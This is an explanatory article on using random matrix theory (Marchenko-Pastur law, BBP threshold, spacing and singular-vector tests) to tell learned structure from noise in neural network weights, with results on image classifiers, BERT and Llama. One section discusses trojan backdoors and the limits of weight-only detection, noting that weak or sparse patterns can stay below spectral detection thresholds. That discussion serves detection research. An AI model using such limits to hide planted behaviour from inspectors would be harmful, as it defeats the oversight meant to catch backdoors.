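# Telling learned structure from noise in neural network weights by spectral and statistical signatures

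## What does a weight matrix look like before training?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, which are stored in large tables called matrices. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, so the weights of a finished network are some mixture of leftover randomness and learned structure. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart without running the network. Some compare the weights with matrices of pure noise, and others search for traces of behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the model. The natural starting point is the weight matrix before training, when it contains only noise and its statistics follow exact laws.

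### Layers and their starting values

A layer turns a list of m numbers into a list of n. Its weight matrix has n rows and m columns, and each row holds the weights for one weighted sum of all the inputs. The layer then adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, studied a small network of this kind that sorts colour images into ten classes. It takes in the 3,072 numbers of an image, passes them through three layers of 512 and outputs ten numbers, the largest of which marks the predicted class. Each matrix between two of the 512-wide layers holds 262,144 weights.

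Before training starts, the software fills each matrix with independent random numbers of mean zero. Their variance depends on the size of the layer, because a sum over many inputs grows with the number of terms, and badly scaled weights would make the signal grow or shrink too much over many layers. A common recipe, called Glorot or Xavier initialization, sets the variance to 2 divided by the total number of inputs and outputs. Other recipes use other constants, and some draw from a Gaussian distribution while others draw from a uniform one. The choice of distribution hardly matters here, since both give the same distribution of singular values, as Thamm and colleagues note.

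### What singular values measure

The single entries of such a matrix reveal little. A better summary comes from what the matrix does to space. Take every input of length 1; together these form a sphere in m dimensions. The matrix turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values. Each one comes with a pair of singular vectors, an input direction and the output direction to which the matrix sends it. In symbols,

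W = U diag(ν₁, …, ν_m) Vᵀ,

where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U the output directions, and the ν the stretch factors. The largest and smallest singular values are the best possible constants in a two-sided bound, as Rudelson and Vershynin (2010) explain in their survey *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*: the matrix stretches no input by more than the one or by less than the other. Many papers work with the squares of the singular values, which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The whole set, squared or not, is the spectrum of the matrix.

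If training makes a layer respond to one particular pattern, and that pattern is strong enough, the layer gains a direction that it stretches more than expected by chance.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

A matrix of independent noise has a broad spectrum of singular values, so it stretches some inputs more than others even though it has no preferred direction. Take a 1024 by 256 matrix whose independent entries have variance 1/1024. Each column has a squared length close to 1, because it is the sum of 1024 squares that average 1/1024. If the columns were exactly perpendicular, all 256 singular values would be close to 1. But two random columns overlap slightly, with an inner product of typical size 1/32. Each overlap is negligible alone, but every column has 255 of them, and their squares add up to about a quarter, which is the variance of the squared singular values around their mean of 1.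 The breadth of the spectrum depends on the ratio of columns to rows.

Marchenko and Pastur worked out the exact shape in 1967. Let an n by m matrix, with m at most n, have independent entries of mean zero and variance s². As the matrix grows with m/n held fixed, its singular values fall between

a = s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and b = s√n (1 + √(m/n)),

and their density at a point ν between the two ends is

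P(ν) = √((b² − ν²)(ν² − a²)) / (π m s² ν).

In the example, s√n is 1 and √(m/n) is 1/2, so the singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5. Their squares run from 0.25 to 2.25, the range that Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives for a table of data with four times as many observations as variables. Under the Glorot recipe, the entries of the same matrix would have variance 1/640, and the singular values would run from 0.63 to 1.90, with a distribution of the same shape. In the extreme case of a square matrix, the range reaches down to zero and the density is a quarter circle.

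The formula depends only on the mean and variance of the entries. Rudelson and Vershynin compare this with the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent numbers follow a bell curve whatever their own distribution. *Neural Spectral Capacity* (2026), which uses the law to score network designs before training, lists Xavier, Kaiming and truncated normal as the standard initialization recipes that the law covers. In the image classifier of Thamm and colleagues, the spectrum of an untrained 512 by 512 layer agreed well with the formula, which has no free parameters.

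### The edge of the spectrum

The law gives the fraction of singular values in any interval, so a few values among thousands could fall outside the predicted range without contradicting it. Tests for learned structure rely on such outliers and therefore need a stronger result. Bai and Yin proved, as Rudelson and Vershynin report, that if the entries have a finite fourth moment (the average of their fourth power), the largest and smallest singular values converge to the two ends of the range. In a very large noise matrix, then, no singular value lies noticeably outside that range.

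The largest singular value is the maximum, over all pairs of input and output directions, of the strength with which the matrix connects them. For any fixed pair, this strength is a sum of many independent terms, and the chance that it exceeds a level t shrinks like exp(−ct²) for some constant c. There are infinitely many pairs, but a finite grid comes close enough to all of them, and the number of points in the grid grows exponentially with the dimension. Once t passes a certain multiple of √n, the chance for each pair is small enough to offset the number of grid points, and almost surely no pair reaches that level. This argument gives the right order of magnitude. For Gaussian entries, a finer comparison due to Gordon also gives the constant and leads to a bound that holds for matrices of any size. The chance that some singular value falls outside the range by more than t times s is at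 most 2 exp(−t²/2). In the 1024 by 256 example, the chance of finding a value above 1.65 or below 0.35 is at most about 1 in 50,000.

The actual fluctuations are far smaller than this bound allows. In the limit of large matrices, they follow the Tracy-Widom distribution, which has a longer upper tail. With the theoretical centre and scale, the largest singular value in the example has a mean of about 1.49 and a standard deviation of about 0.009, so a value of 1.55 would be more than six standard deviations above the mean. Relative to its size, the largest squared singular value fluctuates on a scale of n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary averages. Johnstone attributes the difference to repulsion between the squared singular values. Their joint probability contains the difference between every pair as a factor, so near-coincidences are rare and each value constrains its neighbours.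 Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied these results to trained networks. For the layers they considered, which had at least about 400 columns, they put the largest chance deviation of the top squared singular value at about 0.02 and expected outliers to be obvious in many cases.

In a small matrix, a singular value slightly outside the predicted range can still be noise. Johnstone gives the example of a 10 by 10 table of data, for which the law puts the squared singular values, suitably scaled, between 0 and 4. If the largest is 4.25, it lies outside that range, but the Tracy-Widom approximation gives a 6% chance of a more extreme value under pure noise, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

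Heavy-tailed entries disturb the largest value more than small matrix size does. Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, showed that, with entries scaled to unit variance, the largest value keeps its Tracy-Widom fluctuations if and only if the chance that an entry exceeds t falls faster than 1/t⁴. Otherwise, the chance that the largest value exceeds any fixed level does not vanish as the matrix grows. A single large entry can cause this, because a matrix with an entry of size 5 stretches some direction by at least 5, whatever its other entries are. For entries whose tail follows a power law with exponent below 4, Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, proved that the top of the spectrum follows the largest entries of the matrix.

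Suppose the entries in the running example keep their variance of 1/1024 but come from a pure power law, in which the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t³. The chance is then about 37% that at least one entry is larger than 1.5, which by itself carries the largest singular value past the edge. The bulk keeps its Marchenko-Pastur shape, because a finite variance is enough for that. (Martin and Mahoney list exponents between 2 and 4 as giving a power-law spectrum with no edge, even in the limit. That conflicts with the classical theorem for the bulk, though it may describe the top of a finite matrix well enough.) Standard starting values easily meet Ding and Yang's condition, because uniform entries are bounded and Gaussian tails fall faster than any power, but trained weights are not guaranteed to meet it.

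### Noise as a null hypothesis

To use the law as a test, one takes as the null hypothesis that the entries are independent noise with a common variance, works out the spectrum that would follow, and checks whether the observed spectrum is compatible with it. Thamm and colleagues call this a "zero information hypothesis". It does not hold for a trained network as a whole, because the weights encode correlations from the training data and so are clearly not just random, as Martin and Hinrichs (2025) remark in *SETOL*. The hypothesis is still useful for finding where the learning shows in the weights, and how strongly.

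Suppose a trained 1024 by 256 matrix has a singular value of 1.8. This rules out only the hypothesis that the entries are independent noise with variance 1/1024. The cause could be a useful pattern, but it could also be unequal variances among the rows or a few outlier entries. The assumed variance may also be wrong, since it has to be estimated from the trained matrix itself. And if each test has a 1% false positive rate, testing a model with several hundred matrices will produce a few false positives by chance.

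Agreement with the law is even weaker evidence, because it means only that this test found no structure. Thamm and colleagues give a counterexample in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network that has the same architecture and random weights. Even if the student succeeds perfectly, a comparison with random matrices cannot locate what it has learned, because what it has learned is itself a set of random numbers. The law also constrains only the singular values, so one could replace the singular vectors of a noise matrix with carefully chosen ones without changing its spectrum.

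Practitioners are often less strict. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) describes the usual convention, which treats singular values inside the Marchenko-Pastur range as noise and those outside it as signal. This rule may work well enough for compressing a network, but the test cannot show that the values inside the range carry no information.

### Backdoors and the case for reading weights

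A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a text. A clean model does the same task but has no planted backdoor. On ordinary inputs, a backdoored model and a clean one can behave alike. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojans, give the example of a system that detects network intrusions. An attacker who poisons its training data can later evade it by putting the trigger into the traffic.

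Someone who downloads a model from a public repository seldom sees the training data and does not know what trigger would activate a backdoor. Ordinary testing leaves the backdoor dormant, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to search. But the downloaded file contains all the weights, and a test that reads only the weights needs no inputs. Reese and colleagues list speed and low computing requirements among the advantages of such a test.

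Training moves the spectra of both clean and backdoored models away from the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes pure noise, so an outlier in the spectrum does not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. A tester looking for backdoors has to compare the suspect model with other trained models, and what counts as normal then depends on which clean models the tester can collect.

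## How strong must a learned pattern be to stand out from noise?

A test for outliers can find a learned pattern only if the pattern is strong enough to produce an outlier. In a simple model that adds a single pattern to a matrix of noise, this minimum strength has an exact value. Training produces patterns of this kind, and some of them stay below the minimum.

### One pattern in a noise matrix

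The spiked model writes the weight matrix as a sum,

W = X + θ p qᵀ.

Here X is an n by m noise matrix, with m at most n and independent entries of variance 1/n. The unit vectors q and p are input and output directions, respectively. The added term takes the part of an input along q, multiplies it by the strength θ, and sends it along p. It has rank one because all its outputs lie on a single line. In a trained layer, X would represent leftover randomness, and the added term would represent something the layer has learned.

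The threshold first appeared in a related problem. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied tables of complex Gaussian data in which a few directions have more variance than the rest. They proved that the largest eigenvalue leaves the bulk only if one of these variances exceeds a critical value. The effect is now known as the BBP transition, after their initials. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the corresponding result for a pattern added to a rectangular noise matrix. With c = m/n, the largest singular value of a large matrix tends to

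√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ if θ > c^(1/4),

and otherwise to the edge of the noise, 1 + √c. The singular vectors change at the same point. Above the threshold they keep a fixed overlap with p and q, and below it the overlap tends to zero.

For the 1024 by 256 matrix from the previous section, c is 1/4, the edge is at 1.5 and the threshold is 0.71. The formulas give the following values. A squared overlap of 1 means that the measured and true directions coincide.

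| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap, input side | Squared overlap, output side | Pattern's share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.14% |
| 0.8 | 1.51 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.39% |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.5% |

A pattern of strength θ = 1 gives a singular value of 1.58, so an outlier's singular value is larger than the strength of the pattern that produced it. The output direction is harder to recover than the input direction because it has 1024 components instead of 256. A pattern of strength 0.8 produces an outlier in theory, but in a matrix of this size its singular value of 1.51 could arise by chance. To be clearly above the noise edge, a pattern needs a strength of about 0.9, which gives a singular value of 1.54.

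The last column compares the pattern with the sum of the squares of all the weights. The noise contributes about 256 to this sum and the pattern contributes θ², so at θ = 1 the pattern accounts for less than half a percent of the total. If the pattern is spread evenly, it changes a typical weight by 1/512, while the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1/32, sixteen times as large, so nobody could find the pattern by looking at single weights. The singular value can reveal it because it combines 262,144 small contributions that all fit the same pair of directions.

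### Where the threshold comes from

Baik and colleagues remarked that their critical value came out of the details of the calculation and that they had no intuitive reason for it. The proof by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi at least makes the mechanism explicit. Suppose W has a singular value z above the noise edge, with input vector v and output vector u, so that Wv = zu and Wᵀu = zv. Write a for the overlap of u with p, and b for the overlap of v with q. Solving the two equations for u and v, and dropping terms that vanish in large matrices, leaves

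a = θ g(z) b and b = θ h(z) a.

h(z) is the average of z/(z² − ν²) over the m singular values ν of the noise. g(z) is the same average with n − m zeros added to the list, making n values. Both equations can hold with nonzero overlaps only if g(z)h(z) = 1/θ². This product is largest at the edge, where it equals 1/√c, and falls as z increases. If 1/θ² is larger than 1/√c, no z satisfies the condition, so there is no outlier. In the example, 1/√c is 2 but θ = 0.6 would require a product of 2.78, so the pattern produces no outlier.

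The product stays finite at the edge because the Marchenko-Pastur density falls to zero there. By contrast, all singular values of a random orthogonal matrix equal 1, so the product grows without limit as z approaches 1 and the threshold is zero. A pattern of strength 0.6 would move the largest singular value of a square orthogonal matrix from 1 to 1.34.

### Patterns below the threshold

A pattern of strength 0.6 is easy to detect if its directions p and q are known. Anyone who knows them can compute pᵀWq, the strength with which the matrix connects the two directions. Noise alone gives a number of typical size 1/32, and the pattern adds 0.6, about 19 standard deviations. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to search all pairs of directions for the strongest connection. Noise alone gives some pair a strength of 1.5 by chance, so the search finds that pair instead of the pattern. The next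 layer of a network does not need to search, because training adjusts its weights together with those of this layer, so they can come to pick out p.

Shmalo (2026), in *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws*, calls a signal below the threshold invisible, not merely hard to see. That is right for the largest singular value and its vectors, but other statistics of the matrix still carry a little information. El Alaoui and Jordan (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, worked out how well the best possible test can do against Gaussian noise. When the entries of p and q have random signs and equal size, no test is reliable below the threshold, and the smallest achievable sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate is

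erfc(¼ √(−log(1 − θ⁴/c))),

where erfc is the complementary error function. At θ = 0.6 this comes to about 0.76, compared with 1 for guessing. If half of the matrices contained a pattern, the best test would be right about 62% of the time.

A cruder test shows how fragile this advantage is. The squared norm of the noise in the example is 256, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the pattern adds 0.36. A test on the squared norm alone has a total error of about 0.80, not much worse than the optimum. But it only works if the tester knows the noise variance to much better than 0.14%, and nobody knows the variance of the leftover noise in a trained layer that well. (For certain patterns, sparse ones being the usual example, recovery is possible below the threshold but computationally expensive, which matters for planted backdoors.)

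### One gradient step

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the training examples, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analysed how a single step changes the first layer of a two-layer network. The starting weights and the inputs are Gaussian, and each label is the output of a fixed target function plus noise.

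Each neuron's gradient is a sum over examples of the input vector times the example's error, the neuron's output weight and the slope of the activation function. At the start of training, the network's output is close to zero, so the error is essentially the label. The slopes differ between neurons and examples, but replacing them with their average is a good approximation. The gradient then becomes a rank-one matrix, formed from a single input direction, the label-weighted average of the training inputs, and a single list of output weights. Ba and colleagues proved that the largest singular value of the remainder, the difference between the true gradient and this matrix, shrinks relative to that of the whole gradient roughly like one over the square root of the number of examples.

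After the step, the weight matrix is therefore noise plus one pattern, whose strength is proportional to the learning rate. The largest singular value follows the formula above, so it stays at the edge of the bulk when the learning rate is small and separates from it when the rate is larger. The bulk keeps its Marchenko-Pastur shape in both cases.

The new singular vector only partly lines up with the linear part of the target function, because an average over finitely many examples also contains sampling noise. This noise makes the pattern stronger. Even if the target has no linear part, the formula gives an outlier for a large enough step, and that outlier reflects only accidents of the training sample. An outlier in this model shows that training has pushed the weights in a consistent direction, but not necessarily a useful one.

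Useful learning can also happen without an outlier. For targets that depend on a single direction and have a linear part, Ba and colleagues proved that the gradient step lowers the prediction error once the output layer has been refitted on fresh data. This holds for every fixed positive learning rate, including those too small to produce an outlier. However, with a fixed learning rate, the network cannot beat the best linear predictor. To do so, it needs a learning rate that grows with the square root of the number of neurons.

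### Spectra after full training

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, followed a similar network to the end of training. It had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons, and learned from 2,000 examples whose targets depended mainly on one direction of the input. They trained it with ordinary gradient descent, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

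| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Final spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 22.0 | 0.238 | Bulk plus one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |

Larger changes in the spectrum went with lower test error. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights, had a test error of 0.319. Only the two runs with a changed spectrum did better. The other two also learned a good deal, explaining 64% and 61% of the variance (R² = 0.64 and 0.61), although their histograms of singular values looked the same before and after training.

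They also proved that gradient descent on the first layer of a sufficiently wide network cannot change the bulk, because the total distance the weights travel is too small compared with the size of the starting matrix. The proof does not rule out single outliers. When they repeated the SGD run with different learning rates, an outlier appeared only above a certain rate, and its singular vector lined up with the target's direction. A threshold like the one found for one step therefore also exists in complete training runs, at least in this small network with artificial data.

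The heavy tail is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that it helps only when it lines up with the structure of the task. One network had heavy-tailed weights but an R² of −0.48, which is worse than always predicting the average label. In another experiment, the target depended on five directions, and training with Adam aligned the leading singular vectors with those directions much better than the other two methods did.

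### How singular values move during training

*From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) derives an equation for how each singular value changes during SGD training. The equation combines a drift from the gradient, a repulsion between neighbouring singular values, and noise from the random choice of batches. Only the drift carries information about the task. The repulsion and the noise spread the spectrum out even when the average gradient is zero, so the bulk can be wider after training than at initialization without containing any learned pattern.

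In a comparison over 800 batches, the equation's predictions followed the eight largest singular values of a layer in an image classifier until about batch 300, then drifted away. The likely cause is the assumption that the random kicks are equally strong in all directions, which the paper's own measurements contradict. The paper also derives a final distribution and describes it as having power-law tails, but the density it gives falls off like exp(−aσ²) for large singular values σ, much faster than any power law.

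The balance between drift and random fluctuations depends on the training settings. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) maps this dependence for a network with two hidden layers. If the ratio of learning rate to batch size is too high, fluctuations dominate and prevent learning. If the starting weights are too large, the neurons saturate, the gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls. The network learns well between these extremes. The singular values move differently in each regime, and they can change a lot in the fluctuation-dominated regime even though the network learns little.

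When the gradient pushes consistently in one direction, its contributions add up. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) defines a "BBP time", the number of training steps after which the first outlier leaves the bulk, and treats the signal accumulated before then as too weak to change the largest singular value detectably. The same pattern can therefore be absent from the spectrum of an early checkpoint and obvious in a later one.

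After long training, a spike can lie far beyond the noise edge and still account for little of a matrix's variance. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) studies a student network that learns from a teacher, and splits the student's weights into a part aligned with the teacher and a remainder. The remainder's largest eigenvalue averaged 63.3 over five runs, compared with an initial noise edge of 4, but accounted for only about 5.5% of the remainder's variance.

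### Many weak patterns

A real layer presumably learns many patterns. Shmalo proved that the threshold applies to each of them separately, even when their number grows with the size of the matrix, as long as it remains a vanishing fraction of that size. Each pattern above the threshold produces an outlier in the same place as it would alone, and patterns below the threshold produce none, however many there are. A spectrum without outliers therefore limits how strong each pattern can be, but not their combined effect.

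Suppose the 1024 by 256 matrix contains sixteen patterns of strength 0.3, with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. Together they hold about 0.6% of the squared norm. In a matrix of this size, they raise the top of the spectrum by about 0.005, which is less than its chance variation, and a slightly larger noise variance would have almost the same effect. For an input of length 1 made up of the sixteen input directions, the noise produces an output of length about 1. This output is spread over 1024 dimensions, so the part in the sixteen output directions has a length of only about 0.125. The patterns add an output of length 0.3 in those directions. A next layer that reads only those directions therefore receives more than twice as much learned signal as noise.

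Only a limited amount of structure can go undetected in this way. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, studied the case where the number of patterns is proportional to the matrix size. The patterns then deform the bulk, and if they are strong enough, a continuous band of singular values separates from it.

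## Where do trained networks depart from random matrices?

A layer can keep its Marchenko-Pastur bulk and still contain many weak patterns, so the shape of the spectrum is a coarse test. Finer tests from random matrix theory use the gaps between neighbouring singular values, how evenly the values fill longer stretches of the spectrum, and the entries of the singular vectors. Researchers have run these tests on image classifiers and language models, then deleted parts of the spectrum to see which parts the networks depend on.

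### Spacings between singular values

The singular values of a noise matrix repel each other, so very small gaps between neighboring values are rare. To compare gaps from different parts of the spectrum, researchers "unfold" it by replacing each singular value with the number of singular values expected below it, according to a smoothed version of the spectrum. The average gap is then 1 everywhere, whatever the spectrum's shape.

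Eugene Wigner presented a formula for the gaps at a nuclear physics conference in 1956, as *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) recounts. He solved the smallest case and guessed that large matrices behave in the same way. A symmetric 2 by 2 matrix with diagonal entries x and y and off-diagonal entry z has two eigenvalues that lie √((x − y)² + 4z²) apart. The gap closes only if x = y and z = 0 at the same time. If the entries are Gaussian with suitable variances, the gap is the length of a random vector in the plane. Scaled to a mean of 1, it has the density

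P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4),

now known as the Wigner surmise. According to *Exploring continuous beta-ensembles* (2026), the formula is exact for 2 by 2 Gaussian matrices and an excellent approximation for larger ones. For the squared singular values of a rectangular noise matrix, it holds only when the matrix is large.

If the singular values were independent of each other, the gaps would have the density exp(−s) instead. In a layer with 512 singular values, about 49 gaps would then be smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with an expected 4 under the Wigner surmise.

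### Number variance and vector entries

Repulsion also acts over longer distances. The number variance Σ²(l) is the variance of the number of unfolded singular values in an interval of length l. For independent values it equals l. For a large noise matrix it grows only logarithmically,

Σ²(l) ≈ (2/π²) [ln(2πl) + γ + 1 − π²/8],

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. An interval that should hold ten singular values therefore holds ten give or take one, compared with give or take three for independent values.

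The last test checks whether the entries of a singular vector look random. In a noise matrix, a singular vector points in a random direction, so its m entries look like draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter-Thomas distribution. A vector that concentrates on a few neurons, or whose entries mostly share one sign, fails the test. But because the test uses only the histogram of the entries, it can't distinguish noise from a learned direction that spreads over many neurons with Gaussian-looking entries, even if that direction is useful to the network.

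### Image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues applied all three tests to trained image classifiers. They trained three copies of their 512-wide network, a slightly wider version, and a small convolutional network, all on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set. They also downloaded AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, three larger classifiers already trained on ImageNet. The 512-wide networks classified all their training images and about 55% of new ones correctly, so training had changed them.

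The gaps still followed the Wigner surmise. Thamm and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. The p-value was 0.40 for the second 512-wide layer of their main example and ranged from 0.16 to 0.99 over 22 layers in the eight networks, so the test did not reject the surmise for any layer. These p-values are a little higher than expected. If they were exact, the chance that all 22 would reach 0.16 is only about 2%. The test assumes independent data, but neighbouring gaps are correlated, which probably biases it towards acceptance. The number variance also grew logarithmically, with only small differences between trained and untrained weights.

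The singular vectors gave a different result. Most of them looked random, but the Porter-Thomas test failed for those with the largest singular values. The one exception was the small convolutional network, where vectors at both ends of the spectrum failed in one layer. Thamm and colleagues put less weight on that result because the matrix has a rank of only 300. They conclude that most of each weight matrix contains no relevant information and that the learned part may sit in the largest singular values and their vectors alone. (They also found that the large singular values mostly do not follow a power law.)

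### Lazy and rich training

How much of a network's learning these tests detect depends on how far its weights move during training. In "lazy" training they barely move from their random starting values, while in "rich" training they change substantially. Thamm and colleagues controlled this by multiplying the network's output scores by a constant α before converting them into probabilities, and dividing the training loss by α². With a large α, tiny changes in the weights are enough to change the predictions. Their results for the second 512-wide layer follow.

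| Training | α | Test accuracy | Spectrum | Vectors that fail the Porter-Thomas test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | Many large singular values | Those with the largest and the smallest singular values |
| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | Some large singular values | Those with the largest singular values |
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | Almost unchanged | None |

The gaps and the number variance agreed with random matrix theory in all three cases. The lazy network reached 50.4% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing, even though its weights passed every test for randomness. When Thamm and colleagues reset this network's second layer to its starting values, accuracy fell to 42.3%. Training this layer had therefore added about eight percentage points, but no test detected the change in its weights. They attribute this to the change being small compared with the starting noise.

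Their remedy is to subtract the starting weights and test the difference. In the difference matrix, the vectors with the largest singular values fail the Porter-Thomas test, which reveals the learned part. The gaps between its singular values, however, still follow the Wigner surmise. Since this matrix consists entirely of the changes training made to the layer, a matrix can pass the spacing test and still contain learned structure. The surmise holds for a very wide class of matrices, including many with strong structure. It would fail if a layer had split into many unconnected blocks, because singular values from different blocks do not repel each other, but ordinary learning seems to leave the distribution of gaps unchanged.

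### Attention matrices in language models

Language models use the transformer architecture, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates these vectors block by block. Each block has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much one token draws on another, the value matrix determines what the first token receives, and the attention-output matrix adds the result to that token's vector.

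Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory*, examined Google's 2018 model BERT and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In units that put the noise edge of a square matrix at 2, BERT's query and key matrices had outlying singular values above 3. Its value and attention-output matrices had few outliers, all below 2.5. Llama showed the same pattern. Training had also steadily shrunk Llama's weights, which rescales a noise spectrum without changing its shape, so they compared each Llama matrix with noise of the same variance.

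Staats and colleagues conclude that features are learned mainly in the query and key matrices, while the value and attention-output matrices stay in the lazy regime. However, their tests on singular vectors showed that the attention-output vectors with the largest singular values in BERT were clearly not random. In one attention-output matrix from the middle of Llama, the vectors with the largest and smallest singular values also failed the randomness tests.

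A larger survey seems to contradict the division between matrix types. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) counted outliers in eleven transformers with up to eight billion parameters. In LLaMA-2-7B, whose attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, it found an average of 1,519 outliers per query matrix and 1,393 per attention-output matrix.

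The likely reason is their estimate of the noise. For a square matrix, their rule places the edge at twice the median squared singular value. In pure noise, the median is 0.65 times the mean and the true edge is four times the mean, so the rule sets the edge at about a third of its correct value. By this rule, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of pure noise would have about 1,290 "outliers" holding 72% of its squared norm. The reported share for the attention-output matrices was 79%. Most of the counted outliers would therefore have been there before training, and the counts are compatible with attention-output matrices that stay fairly close to noise. Dewage and colleagues also report that value matrices have far fewer outliers in models where several attention heads share one set of keys and values, but those matrices are smaller (1,024 by 4,096 in LLaMA-3-8B), so noise alone would give them fewer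 outliers under this rule.

Longer training takes the spectra further from any simple law. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) tracked the matrices of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, in OLMo 2 models. After 20 billion training tokens, the spectra had a random-looking bulk with the beginnings of a heavy tail. From 100 billion tokens on, they developed outliers and several narrow peaks, and neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor a power law described them well. The same happened in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The feed-forward matrices stayed closer to the simpler shape. Staats and colleagues analysed whole query matrices, which combine all the heads of a block, so peaks in single heads may average out in their histograms.

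### Structure at the small end

In a non-square matrix, outliers can also lie below the noise range. Staats and colleagues found outliers both above and below it in BERT's first feed-forward matrix, which has four times as many rows as columns. The singular vectors for the largest and smallest singular values also failed the randomness test. Averaged over all blocks, the departures were strongest for the smallest singular values.

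To check that these vectors reflect something in the data, Staats and colleagues compared them with the layer's inputs. They ran BERT on passages from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and averaged xxᵀ over the vectors x that entered the layer. The leading eigenvectors of this activation covariance matrix are the directions in which the inputs are largest. They then recorded each weight-matrix singular vector's largest overlap with any of the eigenvectors. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 0.036, and the largest of 768 such overlaps is about 0.12. In the first block's feed-forward matrix, the overlaps exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum but were much smaller inside the Marchenko-Pastur range.

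This helps explain how a small singular value can matter. If the inputs are large in some direction, even a weak response to that direction produces a sizeable output. The layer may have learned to shrink a component that would otherwise dominate the rest. That component could be the signal that marks each token's position in the text, which Staats and colleagues consider the most likely source of the very large eigenvalues in the covariance.

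A language model's unembedding matrix provides a clearer case. It turns the last token vector into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed this vector along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Compared with random changes of the same length, these changes moved the scores less but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

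A singular value measures how far the scores move across the whole vocabulary, counting every token equally, but the prediction depends almost entirely on the differences between the few plausible tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, slightly raising one score and lowering the other changes the prediction, while the same shift between two implausible tokens has almost no effect. Xu found that a large share of the difference between the two leading tokens lies in the directions with the smallest singular values. The average effect comes largely from a minority of texts in which this share is high.

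### Removing singular values

Removing a singular value means setting it to zero and rebuilding the matrix with the same singular vectors. Removing just one from a transformer has almost no effect, so Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type. They used BERT models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on BoolQ. Before any removal, these models answered 73.6% of the validation questions correctly on average over five runs.

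Removing the largest tenth of the singular values reduced performance the most for every type of matrix. In the first feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth also caused a large drop, as the vector tests had suggested. In the key matrices, the vectors with small singular values also failed the randomness test, but removing them made no significant difference on BoolQ, though it lowered the score on WiC, a task about word meanings. A direction can hold learned information that a given benchmark doesn't test, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

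The version published in 2025 as *Small Singular Values Matter* adds an experiment on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Removing singular values that depart from the predictions of random matrix theory raised perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk. This supports using such departures to find important parts of a matrix.

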